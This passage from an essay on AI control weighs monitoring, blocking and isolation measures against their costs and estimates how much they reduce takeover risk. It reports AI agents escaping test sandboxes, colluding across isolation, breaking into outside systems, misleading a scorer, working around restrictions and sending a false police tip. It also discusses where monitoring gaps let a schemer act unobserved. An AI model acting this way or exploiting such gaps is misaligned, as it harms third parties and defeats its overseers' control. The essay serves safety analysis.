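Shlegeris described two levels of investment to 80,000 Hours. At level 1, a company has a control team that can review what its AI agents have done. The people who build the agents must send the team the agents' logs, but they don't have to change anything or accept worse performance. At level 2, the control team can also change how the agents run, such as by splitting a long task among agents that each see only a small part of it. Shlegeris thought this might drastically reduce the risk, but it would probably make the agents somewhat less useful, so the people building them would not want it by default. His "stretch goal",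 if powerful AI arrives soon, was to get companies to use level 2 for at least their most sensitive work.

Level 1 is after-the-fact monitoring, or reviewing logs once the AI has acted. It can expose an attack but can't stop one that succeeds before anybody reads the log. Stopping such an attack requires blocking, where an action has to wait for review. Shlegeris therefore wanted even a low-effort company to replace some suspicious actions automatically, and thought the company would be in a pretty bad situation if it didn't. He was optimistic that companies would implement mediocre or pretty good versions of these techniques.

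Shlegeris doubted that companies had the time or willingness to implement all of the 40 or so manageable measures on his list. Around 2020, he had thought the problem might need fundamental new insights instead.

How much risk a company removes depends a good deal on how many of the 40 measures it implements. If each measure removed 5% of whatever risk remained, all 40 would remove 87% of the risk, 20 would remove 64%, and 10 would remove 40%. A company that implemented the best measures first would do better than this. The company would do worse if the AI could find out which measures were missing and attack there.

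Companies have other reasons to take some of these steps. Shlegeris pointed out that some had promised to protect their models from a single rogue employee, which requires many of the same precautions. But he wasn't confident that all of them would do so in time, partly because letting employees do as they like is so convenient.

### The dispute over ten concerned employees

*Ten people on the inside* is mostly about one version of the rushed unreasonable developer. Ten employees worry about catastrophic misalignment, while their company only pays lip service to AI risk. They can install safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to put up with them than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and they can't make colleagues' work harder, because colleagues would remove any that did. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute.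 He thought ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, but he didn't say by how much.

If the company is the clear leader, more responsible companies that have fallen behind might do better to develop safety measures for it to use than to make their own AIs safer. If it is one of several equals, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave publishable research to people elsewhere.

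In a comment on *Ten people on the inside*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the ten could achieve much. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder, since even asking busy colleagues for information disturbs them. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated companies' systems are and how many constraints their builders face. Another commenter agreed, adding that people who have only just got something working won't risk breaking it unless they get some benefit in return.

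Shah soon allowed that after-the-fact monitoring of the company's internal use of AI might be an exception. He expected it to make some work slightly harder, and thought the team could win support by combining it with analyses the company wanted. One reply to Shah was that he was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with internal uses of AI.

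They also disagreed about compute. If the company divided its compute equally, ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1%. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to assume more argued that some of the team's projects, such as monitoring internal use, would seem reasonable to others in the company for their own reasons. Shah lowered this 1% to about 0.3%, arguing that a safety team needs less compute than the teams that make models more capable, and that the company presumably values its work less, since otherwise other researchers would already be doing it. A third commenter thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former Superalignment team, and OpenAI had not kept that promise.

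A tenfold difference in the team's compute could decide how much it can monitor. Suppose AI agents use half of the company's compute, and checking an agent's work takes 2% as much compute as producing it. Checking everything would then take 1% of the company's compute. A team with 3% could easily do this, but a team with 0.3% could check only 30% of the work. If it chose what to check at random, any particular action would have a 70% chance of going unchecked. The team could check more with a monitor that uses less compute, but that monitor would probably miss more problems in what it read.

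Shah didn't think the dispute about compute was crucial, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3% of the compute. Whether colleagues will tolerate any disruption matters more. If Shah is right, ten people can get a company to level 1 and not much further, however much compute they have.

The result also depends on who the ten people are. Shah was picturing ten random safety researchers, and thought a well-chosen group might get about 1% of the compute. One reply accepted that some of them would need more hustle and political skill than most safety researchers have. Another commenter said the company could shut them out by restricting what teams know about each other's work, by no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, or by running its most advanced project with a tiny trusted group, in which case the ten might be monitoring the wrong AIs.

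### When a company tries to satisfy somebody else

In his June 2026 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris wrote that he was less keen on this approach than he had been in *Ten people on the inside*, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He still thought a few people with techniques that need few resources could matter a lot. But he also explained why more pressure on companies might achieve less than one would hope.

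Suppose first that safety-minded employees negotiate with the company themselves, perhaps because it needs them to stay. The company agrees to give up some usefulness (roughly, how much its AIs help it achieve its aims), and the employees choose what to ask for in return. They will choose whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness given up. Shlegeris gave 80,000 Hours the example of a chief executive who doesn't much like the safety team but lets it do anything that costs up to 5% of the budget.

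If the pressure comes from third parties with other beliefs or priorities, the company will do what satisfies them. It will calm employees who have strong but poorly informed opinions by fixing whatever they complain about. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their audience will accept, so the company will work on the aspects of safety that are easiest to justify to that audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and prefer ones that outsiders can verify. Company lobbyists may also change the rules before they become law.

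Suppose two measures cost the same. One would reduce the risk of takeover from 30% to 24%, but only specialists can see why. The other would reduce it to 28% and produces a chart that anybody can follow. Safety staff with a fixed budget would choose the first, while a company that needed to reassure the public might choose the second and give up two thirds of the possible reduction. Somebody who knew only how much the company had spent couldn't tell which measure it had chosen.

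Shlegeris sees an advantage for control here, because outsiders can check control more reliably than they can check alignment. A company that isn't sincerely trying therefore has less room to implement control badly without anyone noticing.

The opening talk at *ControlConf 2026* suggested that the field may already have enough techniques, and that the main constraint may be how much capability companies will give up for safety. The events of 2026 provide a partial test of this hypothesis. They don't measure the risk of takeover, because the AIs involved were trying to complete tasks or get good scores, not to gain lasting power over humanity.

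### Where the safeguards were missing

Company-built monitoring did fairly well in its first outside test. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access and help from staff. He found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them before METR published its account in March. METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

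That conclusion applies to one model. METR thought the AIs of early 2026 would find it very hard to do what Rein did, so the same weaknesses could matter much more with a better model. Testers have also found new weaknesses since. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities". The techniques themselves still need work, so the hypothesis from ControlConf can't be entirely right.

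The worst failures of the year, however, happened where companies had not applied safeguards they already had. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

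OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring its models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of its main training runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in the incident. The other protections that OpenAI gives its customers did not run on those evaluations either, because the company wanted to find out what the models could do without them.

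In OpenAI's later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

The second result may overstate how well the monitors work. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the early July version might have taken longer to detect it. The agents may also have been easier to catch than a schemer would be. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did try to mislead the automated scorer.

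Anthropic had a similar gap. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence when it needed several. That layer was the configuration of the test environment, which an outside evaluator had set up incorrectly. Anthropic had been extending its monitoring of AI agents inside the company since the spring, but this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

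Both companies therefore had their weakest protection in some of the places where they most needed it. In cybersecurity evaluations, a model tries to break into computer systems, often after the company has removed the model's usual safeguards. A commenter on Shlegeris's June post pointed out the danger of giving such models targets to attack with less monitoring.

A company's average coverage can therefore be misleading. Suppose monitoring removes 80% of the risk wherever it runs and covers 90% of what the company's AIs do. If the risk is spread evenly, monitoring removes 72% of the total. But if half of the risk comes from the 10% of activity that isn't monitored, monitoring removes only 40%. A schemer that knew where the gaps were could wait until it was working in one, which would reduce the benefit further.

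The companies could have closed at least part of the gap earlier. OpenAI already had working monitors, and now requires them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Within weeks of its July disclosure, Anthropic was using a system it had built to block attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. This supports the view that before July the companies lacked attention or willingness more than technology.

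### How long the companies took to react

Implementation quality also depends on how quickly a company responds to problems, and both companies responded more slowly than a control researcher would normally assume. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May sighting was. OpenAI repaired some weaknesses and restarted the evaluations, but the agents soon got round its restrictions again. It began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

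Shlegeris's argument that the first catch can end the contest therefore needs a stricter definition of a catch. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the behaviour, but the people able to stop it had not understood what it meant. In the example of an AI with a 10% chance of success per attack, the AI's overall chance of success rises to 18% if the company acts on only half of its catches.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who may stop a run. In the most serious cases, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A small team could not easily make such a change alone, because it gives safety staff the power to interrupt other people's work.

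On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic considered the effects minimal and much less severe than those of the earlier incidents. But the company still cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable.

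Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The police filtered out the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable". Shah thought companies would accept after-the-fact monitoring more easily than any other measure, and this case shows how slow it can be. The delay did little harm here, but it would have given an AI trying to seize computers more than two months before anybody knew.

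Anthropic also tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had found, and the tools stopped all of them. As with OpenAI's monitors, this doesn't show how well they would work on new cases.

Human review can also fail even when an automated system works. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and Anthropic suspects this contributed to its July incidents. Checking training environments is part of alignment rather than control, but the same workload pressure could affect staff who review alerts about AI agents.

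### What the companies gave up for safety

Neither company behaved like the unreasonable developer in Shlegeris's essay. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. After the July incidents, it suspended some evaluations and the riskier parts of its training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It said the cost and delays to its research were significant.

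These are much larger concessions than ten tolerated employees could expect. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, but that "neither is stopping". They looked most like Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developers, although the behavior of two companies after a bad summer is weak evidence about the whole industry. A less careful competitor could still create most of the risk.

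When companies improve their safeguards also matters for a forecast. OpenAI made its biggest changes after its agents had attacked another company and the public had found out. Anthropic began its security drive in April, before the disclosures, but OpenAI's announcement in July prompted the review that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. If companies mostly improve their safeguards after visible failures, the safeguards will work best against the kinds of failure that have already happened, and a schemer might attempt a takeover without any such failure coming first.

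It's hard to say how much of this commercial pressure caused. Neither company has said that it left evaluations unmonitored to save money or stay ahead of a rival, and some of the gaps look like ordinary oversights. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments is better evidence that speed made safety work worse. Anthropic distinguishes between one company's decisions to put safety before speed and an industry-wide arrangement to prevent a race to the bottom. It says such an arrangement needs coordination between governments and companies, and it wants a verifiable mechanism as soon as possible.

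### What outside assessors can check

By autumn, outsiders had tested both companies' internal monitoring. This could help identify measures that merely look good, because a red team checks whether a safeguard works, not just whether the company has one. METR also published separate reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

But the assessors depend on the companies for access. For the August investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

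METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write in the report that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Shlegeris described a similar difficulty, but here the assessor has to keep the company willing to take part as well as convince an audience.

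Greenblatt notes that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. So the investigators did not check OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have raised the alarm in time. That claim is one of the most important for judging how well control would have worked, and it rests on the company's own analysis.

Common Dreams quoted two experts who objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They wanted a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. It has asked the companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations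 of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

Wider access would also let assessors look for missing safeguards. Rein's test in the spring covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and a tester who attacks a monitor may not discover that the company isn't running it elsewhere. To judge whether a company meets the conditions behind an estimate of control's benefits, an assessor would need a list of everywhere its most capable models run, including at outside evaluators, and would have to choose which of those places to test.

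## What control costs in compute, delay and usefulness

Control can require compute to run monitoring models and hours of human review. It can also delay an AI's actions while they wait for approval, and block useful work or make it worse. Few figures for these effects are public. OpenAI has published one for compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published several for blocked actions. Neither company seems to have published how many hours its reviewers work or how much its checks slow down its own research.

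### Compute for monitoring models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published about a month after the Hugging Face incident, estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors. The overhead varies a good deal between training and evaluation.

OpenAI's system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use much more compute and look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the course of the whole session. In a system with two stages,

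overhead = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as producing the work did, and the second uses three times as much as producing the work. If the first check sends 1% of the work to the second, the two checks add 4% to the total compute. If it sends 10%, they add 31%. A detector that raises too many false alarms therefore adds a lot of compute, even if the detector itself takes almost none to run.

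Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that using a trusted model as a monitor is not very expensive, because earlier models are usually drastically cheaper to run than later ones. OpenAI's 20% is not negligible, perhaps because its later stages are so thorough. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives no figures for the model that approves or blocks actions, and says only that there may be a "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency".

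According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices that customers pay. For illustration, an overhead of 5% would add $120 a day. The table also shows the effect of applying the 20% estimate to all of this use.

| Researcher | Daily use at list prices | 5% overhead | 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, September | about $1,480 | $74 | $296 |
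| Median, October | $2,400 | $120 | $480 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $1,150 | $4,600 |

OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own compute, so the actual bill would be smaller. But if it has a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead also means running about 17% fewer agents.

OpenAI's researchers value their agents at far more than this. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If agents use a fifth of a team's compute, monitoring them at OpenAI's rate takes 4% of the total. A team that had to choose between monitored agents and no agents should therefore readily accept the monitoring, but if it could also have unmonitored agents, it would see the 4% as a loss.

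A company may also spend more on compute to get a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes how a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute.

### Human review time

People are much harder to add than compute. Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a day, and staff review one in 1,000 at five minutes each. Those 100,000 reviews would take about 8,300 hours, which is an eight-hour day for more than 1,000 people. The company Shlegeris imagined had only 1,000 research staff. If the agents took ten times as many actions, the same reviewers could check only one in 10,000.

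In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If actions grew in line with agent time, a team that reviewed one action in 1,000 in May would have reviewed about one in 11,000 in October by checking the same number of actions.

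The reviewers' capacity also determines how selective the monitor has to be. If attacks are very rare, almost everything the reviewers see will be harmless, so, as Shlegeris pointed out, a team that can review one action in 1,000 needs a monitor that flags no more than 0.1% of harmless actions. Building a monitor that flags so little and still catches most attacks is very hard.

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real internal requests, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* At that rate, 100 million harmless actions a day would produce 400,000 false alarms, four times as many as the reviewers in the example could handle. Anthropic can accept this rate because it uses the monitor to block actions, so nobody has to read every flagged action.

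OpenAI's reviewers have had far less to do in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during red-team tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level. That is about seven alerts a day, which two people could review if each alert took two hours.

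The reviewers' workload was this small partly because the system escalated fewer than one session in 10,000 to them. Safety therefore depended almost entirely on the automated monitor. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees separately reported. This is reassuring about behaviour that employees noticed, but a schemer would try to avoid being noticed.

Extra hours of human review may also add little. The website Hyrax describes a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated check caught 937, or 89%. The people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

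People probably review AI work better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual requests for permission. Some of those users may have rejected a plan only because they wanted a different one, but they were at least reading it. A company with limited staff time would probably do better to have people investigate a few cases carefully than approve actions all day.

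In this test, the automated check used fewer resources than human approval and was safer. It might do worse against a scheming model that has planned how to get past it, especially if the monitor is a copy of that model.

### Delay while actions wait

Blocking each step until it has been checked slows an agent down. For example, if an agent has a task of 1,000 steps and waits two seconds for a check at each one, it loses 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If each step otherwise takes eight seconds, the whole task takes 2 hours 47 minutes instead of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the agent works at 80% of its normal speed.

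After-the-fact monitoring avoids this delay, but it can't stop the first harmful act, and the agent may do much more before anyone intervenes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern, and responders to the most serious alerts then have up to 30 more minutes to pause the activity. An agent taking a step every eight seconds could take another 450 steps in that hour. If it worked 16 times as fast as a person, as in Shlegeris's imagined company, it could do two working days' worth of a person's work in that time.

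Even then, the job may not stop at once. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, in which the model can continue producing output for up to 35 seconds after somebody orders a stop. Control Room has to authorise so many requests that OpenAI temporarily stores its decisions, and a stored authorisation can remain in effect after the order to stop. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

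Companies can make blocking cause much less delay by checking fewer steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment), and a second agent reviews only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. If 5% of the steps in the 1,000-step task crossed the boundary, two-second checks would add less than two minutes instead of 33.

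The gain over human approval is larger still. OpenAI reports that sessions with this system stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. A task that would stop 200 times under manual approval, for a minute each time, would lose more than three hours. With this system, it would stop about once. However, the unreviewed actions are safe only if the sandbox contains them, and OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July.

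Delay also matters less when a researcher is running several agents, because they can look at one agent's results while another waits for approval. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. Running several agents doesn't help when each experiment in a long chain depends on the result of the last.

### Useful work blocked or done worse

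At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a monitor would block about four harmless actions in every 1,000 it checks. How much a block disrupts the work depends on what the agent does next. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the actions it sees, and after a rejection Codex often finds a safer way to continue. Many mistaken rejections may therefore delay the work only briefly.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose team found that roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May had a blocked action. The team still said that approvals had become less of a burden. Anthropic chose this customer to promote the feature, so other teams may be less satisfied.

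Isolation can block more useful work than a monitor does. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now thinks the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access. This removes a dangerous escape route, but it also prevents the models from practising on the live internet.

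A safeguard can also cause outages. Control Room rejects all research requests to run a model when its own service fails. If it were unavailable 0.1% of the time, that research would stop for about nine hours a year.

The control measure that disrupted research most in 2026 was moving it to safer environments. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for upgraded security. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which limited the delay to research that might make later models safer.

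By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that its requirements slowed model releases, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not say how many months it had lost, and control was only part of the reason for the delays. OpenAI had also demanded better evidence that its models were aligned, and some of the new security measures would protect it against human hackers too.

### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

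Control researchers compare measures by how much safety they provide and how much they reduce usefulness. Redwood Research bases safety on the chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming, and usefulness on how well things go if it isn't. On the scale Shlegeris described to 80,000 Hours, usefulness is 0 if the company uses only a weaker model that it trusts, and 1 if it uses the stronger model without precautions.

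Suppose the trusted model completes 40% of tasks, the stronger model completes 80%, and the stronger model with safeguards completes 78%. Usefulness is then

(78 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.95

The safeguards have reduced the company's gain from using the stronger model by 5%, although the number of completed tasks has fallen by only 2.5%.

Redwood sometimes describes a whole company by its "effective serial speed", which is how fast the developer progresses towards its goals compared with how fast it would if it completely ignored the risk from its own AI. In Redwood's example, a measure sets the developer back as much as running all its compute and labour 20% slower, so work that would have taken 12 months takes 15. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is a much smaller burden, because it applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors and doesn't slow down its staff.

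Redwood's broadest definition of safety and usefulness is based on outcomes for the world. Safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that other people cause no catastrophe. Action risk is the chance of the first kind of catastrophe, and inaction risk is the chance of the second.

The chief executive in Shlegeris's example might let the safety team spend up to 5% of the budget, or do anything that degrades performance by no more than 5%. The two-second check could fit within the spending limit if the monitor were cheap, but it would break a performance limit that counted speed, because it would slow the agents by 20%. Monitoring after the fact would meet the performance limit but might use too much compute for the budget. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring takes 5% of a company's total compute if the inference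 it monitors takes 25%, and 12% if that inference takes 60%.

The table shows how a budget affects the choice of measures. The numbers are invented, and the reductions in risk add up.

| Measure | Cost as a share of the budget | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model monitors every action | 1% | 6 points |
| The company replaces the most suspicious actions | 1% | 4 points |
| Staff audit a sample of actions | 3% | 3 points |
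| The company isolates every agent from the others | 8% | 5 points |

With 5% of the budget, the team should choose every measure except isolation, which would reduce the risk by 13 percentage points. If the chief executive raised the limit to 13%, the team could add isolation and remove 18 points in total. If researchers instead found a way to isolate agents using only 3% of the budget, the team could replace the audits with isolation and remove 15 points within the original limit. At 4%, the best choice would stay the same, because isolation would still not fit alongside both of the measures that use the least of the budget.

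This calculation works only if the safety team, rather than the company's outside critics, determines how the company spends the money.

### How cost changes the risk

People often switch off safeguards that get in their way. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about 48% had written rules that allow essentially any shell command. Another Anthropic post reports that users who still get the requests accept 93% of them. Most of these users are customers writing ordinary software. Staff at an AI company have better reasons to be careful, but they would find constant approvals just as tiresome.

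A less effective measure can therefore remove more risk in practice if people use it more consistently. Suppose a strict measure removes 60% of the risk wherever people use it, but they switch it off for a quarter of the work. If the risk is spread evenly across the work, the strict measure removes 45% of the total. A milder measure that removes 50% and stays on for all the work would remove more.

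A control measure can also increase the risk if it slows down a developer that is more careful than its competitors. With a 20% slowdown, Redwood's rushed developer would lose three months of its one-year lead for every 12 months of planned work. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a lead of two to nine months, so the same three-month delay would use up at least a third of the lead and possibly all of it.

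Suppose the careful developer has an action risk of 10% and an inaction risk of 20%. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 28%

A control measure that halves the action risk without raising the inaction risk lowers the total risk to 24%. If the measure slows the developer enough to raise the inaction risk to 22%, the total falls only to about 26%. If the inaction risk rises above about 24%, the measure increases the total risk. An estimate that counts only the reduction in action risk would be the same in all of these cases.

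Shlegeris also pointed out that a company may be hurrying because it needs its AIs to finish alignment research, and safeguards that make them less productive reduce how much of that research gets done. The same applies if the company needs its AIs' help against other AIs that have escaped.

Redwood notes that a developer that finds evidence of scheming should be willing to accept more inaction risk, because its own AIs have become the greater danger. A developer should also devote more resources to safety as it becomes more capable, because extra progress is worth less to it. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

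The argument from inaction risk depends on a race in which the developer's lead matters. If the competitor is equally careful, its catching up does little harm. If competitors make much of their progress by copying the leader, slowing the leader would slow them too, so the lead may be hard to lose. The need for alignment research is a reason to hurry only if there is a deadline. A company with no dangerous rival and no escaped AI to deal with could spend 15 months on the research instead of 12.

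Developers may also be too quick to believe that they are more careful than their competitors. Three companies could each refuse the same 20% slowdown because each thinks the other two are more reckless, although they can't all be right. Their relative positions would stay the same, and all three would have a higher action risk than if they had adopted the measure together.

Some of the people running these companies now say they want to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In an August interview quoted by Zvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought it was "a good time to slow down". These statements aren't binding, and a company deciding alone whether to accept a slowdown still has to guess what its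 competitors will do.

If all the companies had to accept the same slowdown, the leader would keep its lead. A competitor that needed 12 months to reach the leader's current position would need 15. The measure would also make the competitors' AIs safer, which could lower the inaction risk. In the example, if that risk fell from 20% to 15% while the action risk halved, the total risk would fall from 28% to about 19%.

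## From a conditional estimate to an overall one

To estimate how much control would lower the total risk of takeover, a forecaster needs at least four inputs: the starting risk, the share of it that control can reach, the reduction within that share, and how much of that reduction companies achieve in practice. In the calculation below, only the starting risk is a published forecast, Greenblatt's 35% from his podcast with Shlegeris. The reduction of one half comes from an illustration about a data centre that Shlegeris gave 80,000 Hours. The other two inputs are arbitrary and are included only to show the method.

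### The calculation

Suppose that 40% of the risk, or 14 of the 35 percentage points, comes from AIs to which control applies. Shlegeris thinks that smarter, later AIs probably account for most of the risk, which is consistent with 40% but also with 10% or 45%. Out of 100 possible futures, AIs take over early in 14. Later AIs take over in 21 of the remaining 86, so the risk of a later takeover if there is no early one is about 24.4%.

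Now suppose that careful control halves the early risk, compared with whatever control Greenblatt already expected, and that companies implement it fully. Then

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.244) = 29.7%

The total risk falls by 5.3 percentage points, about 15% of the starting risk. If companies achieve only half of the benefit, the early risk falls to 10.5% and the total risk falls by 2.6 points, to 32.4%.

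On these estimates, control would lower the overall risk of AI takeover by about 5.3 percentage points. It would prevent an early takeover in 7 of every 100 futures (35% × 40% × one half), but AIs would still take over in the later phase in about 1.7 of those 7.

For other inputs, let T be the starting risk, a the share that control can reach, r the reduction within that share, and m the fraction of that reduction that companies achieve. Then

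fall in total risk = m × r × a × T × (1 − T) / (1 − a × T)

where (1 − T) / (1 − a × T) is the chance of surviving the later phase.

Even perfect control would leave a total risk of 24.4% in this example, because it wouldn't reduce the risk from the later phase. For perfect control to halve the total risk directly, about 61% of the risk would have to come from AIs that can be controlled. So anyone who agrees with Shlegeris that most of the risk comes later can't expect control to halve the total unless it also makes later AIs safer.

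### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. It shows any drawback that raises inaction risk as a higher later risk, because Greenblatt's 35% estimate already includes takeovers by other developers' AIs.

| Change to the main example | Early risk with control | Later risk | Total risk | Change from 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 24.4% | 29.7% | −5.3 points |
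| Control can reach 10% of the risk | 1.8% | 32.6% | 33.8% | −1.2 points |
| Control can reach 70% of the risk | 12.3% | 13.9% | 24.5% | −10.5 points |
| Companies implement none of it | 14% | 24.4% | 35% | 0 |
| Companies achieve half of the benefit | 10.5% | 24.4% | 32.4% | −2.6 points |
| Controlled AIs' research cuts the later risk by a tenth | 7% | 22.0% | 27.4% | −7.6 points |
| Controlled AIs' research cuts the later risk by a quarter | 7% | 18.3% | 24.0% | −11.0 points |
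| Delay raises the later risk to 27% | 7% | 27% | 32.1% | −2.9 points |
| Delay raises the later risk to 33% | 7% | 33% | 37.7% | +2.7 points |

The overall estimate is most sensitive to the later risk. Cutting that risk by a tenth changes the estimate by about 2.3 points, while making control a tenth more effective against early AIs changes it by only 0.5. So a forecaster who carefully estimates control's direct effect but ignores its effect on the later phase may get the overall estimate badly wrong, even if the ignored effect looks small. The research rows count only research that companies could not have obtained safely without control.

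Of the inputs to the direct effect, the reachable share makes the biggest difference over the ranges shown. The fall is about nine times as large when control can reach 70% of the risk as when it can reach 10%.

The starting risk matters less than one might expect. The same control would remove 1.9 percentage points at a starting risk of 10%, and 6.3 points at about 61%, the average that Lifland's estimates imply. The latter is only one point more than at 35%. With a higher starting risk, more futures would need rescuing early, but fewer of those rescued would survive the later phase. The reduction is therefore largest at a starting risk of about 56% and shrinks above that.

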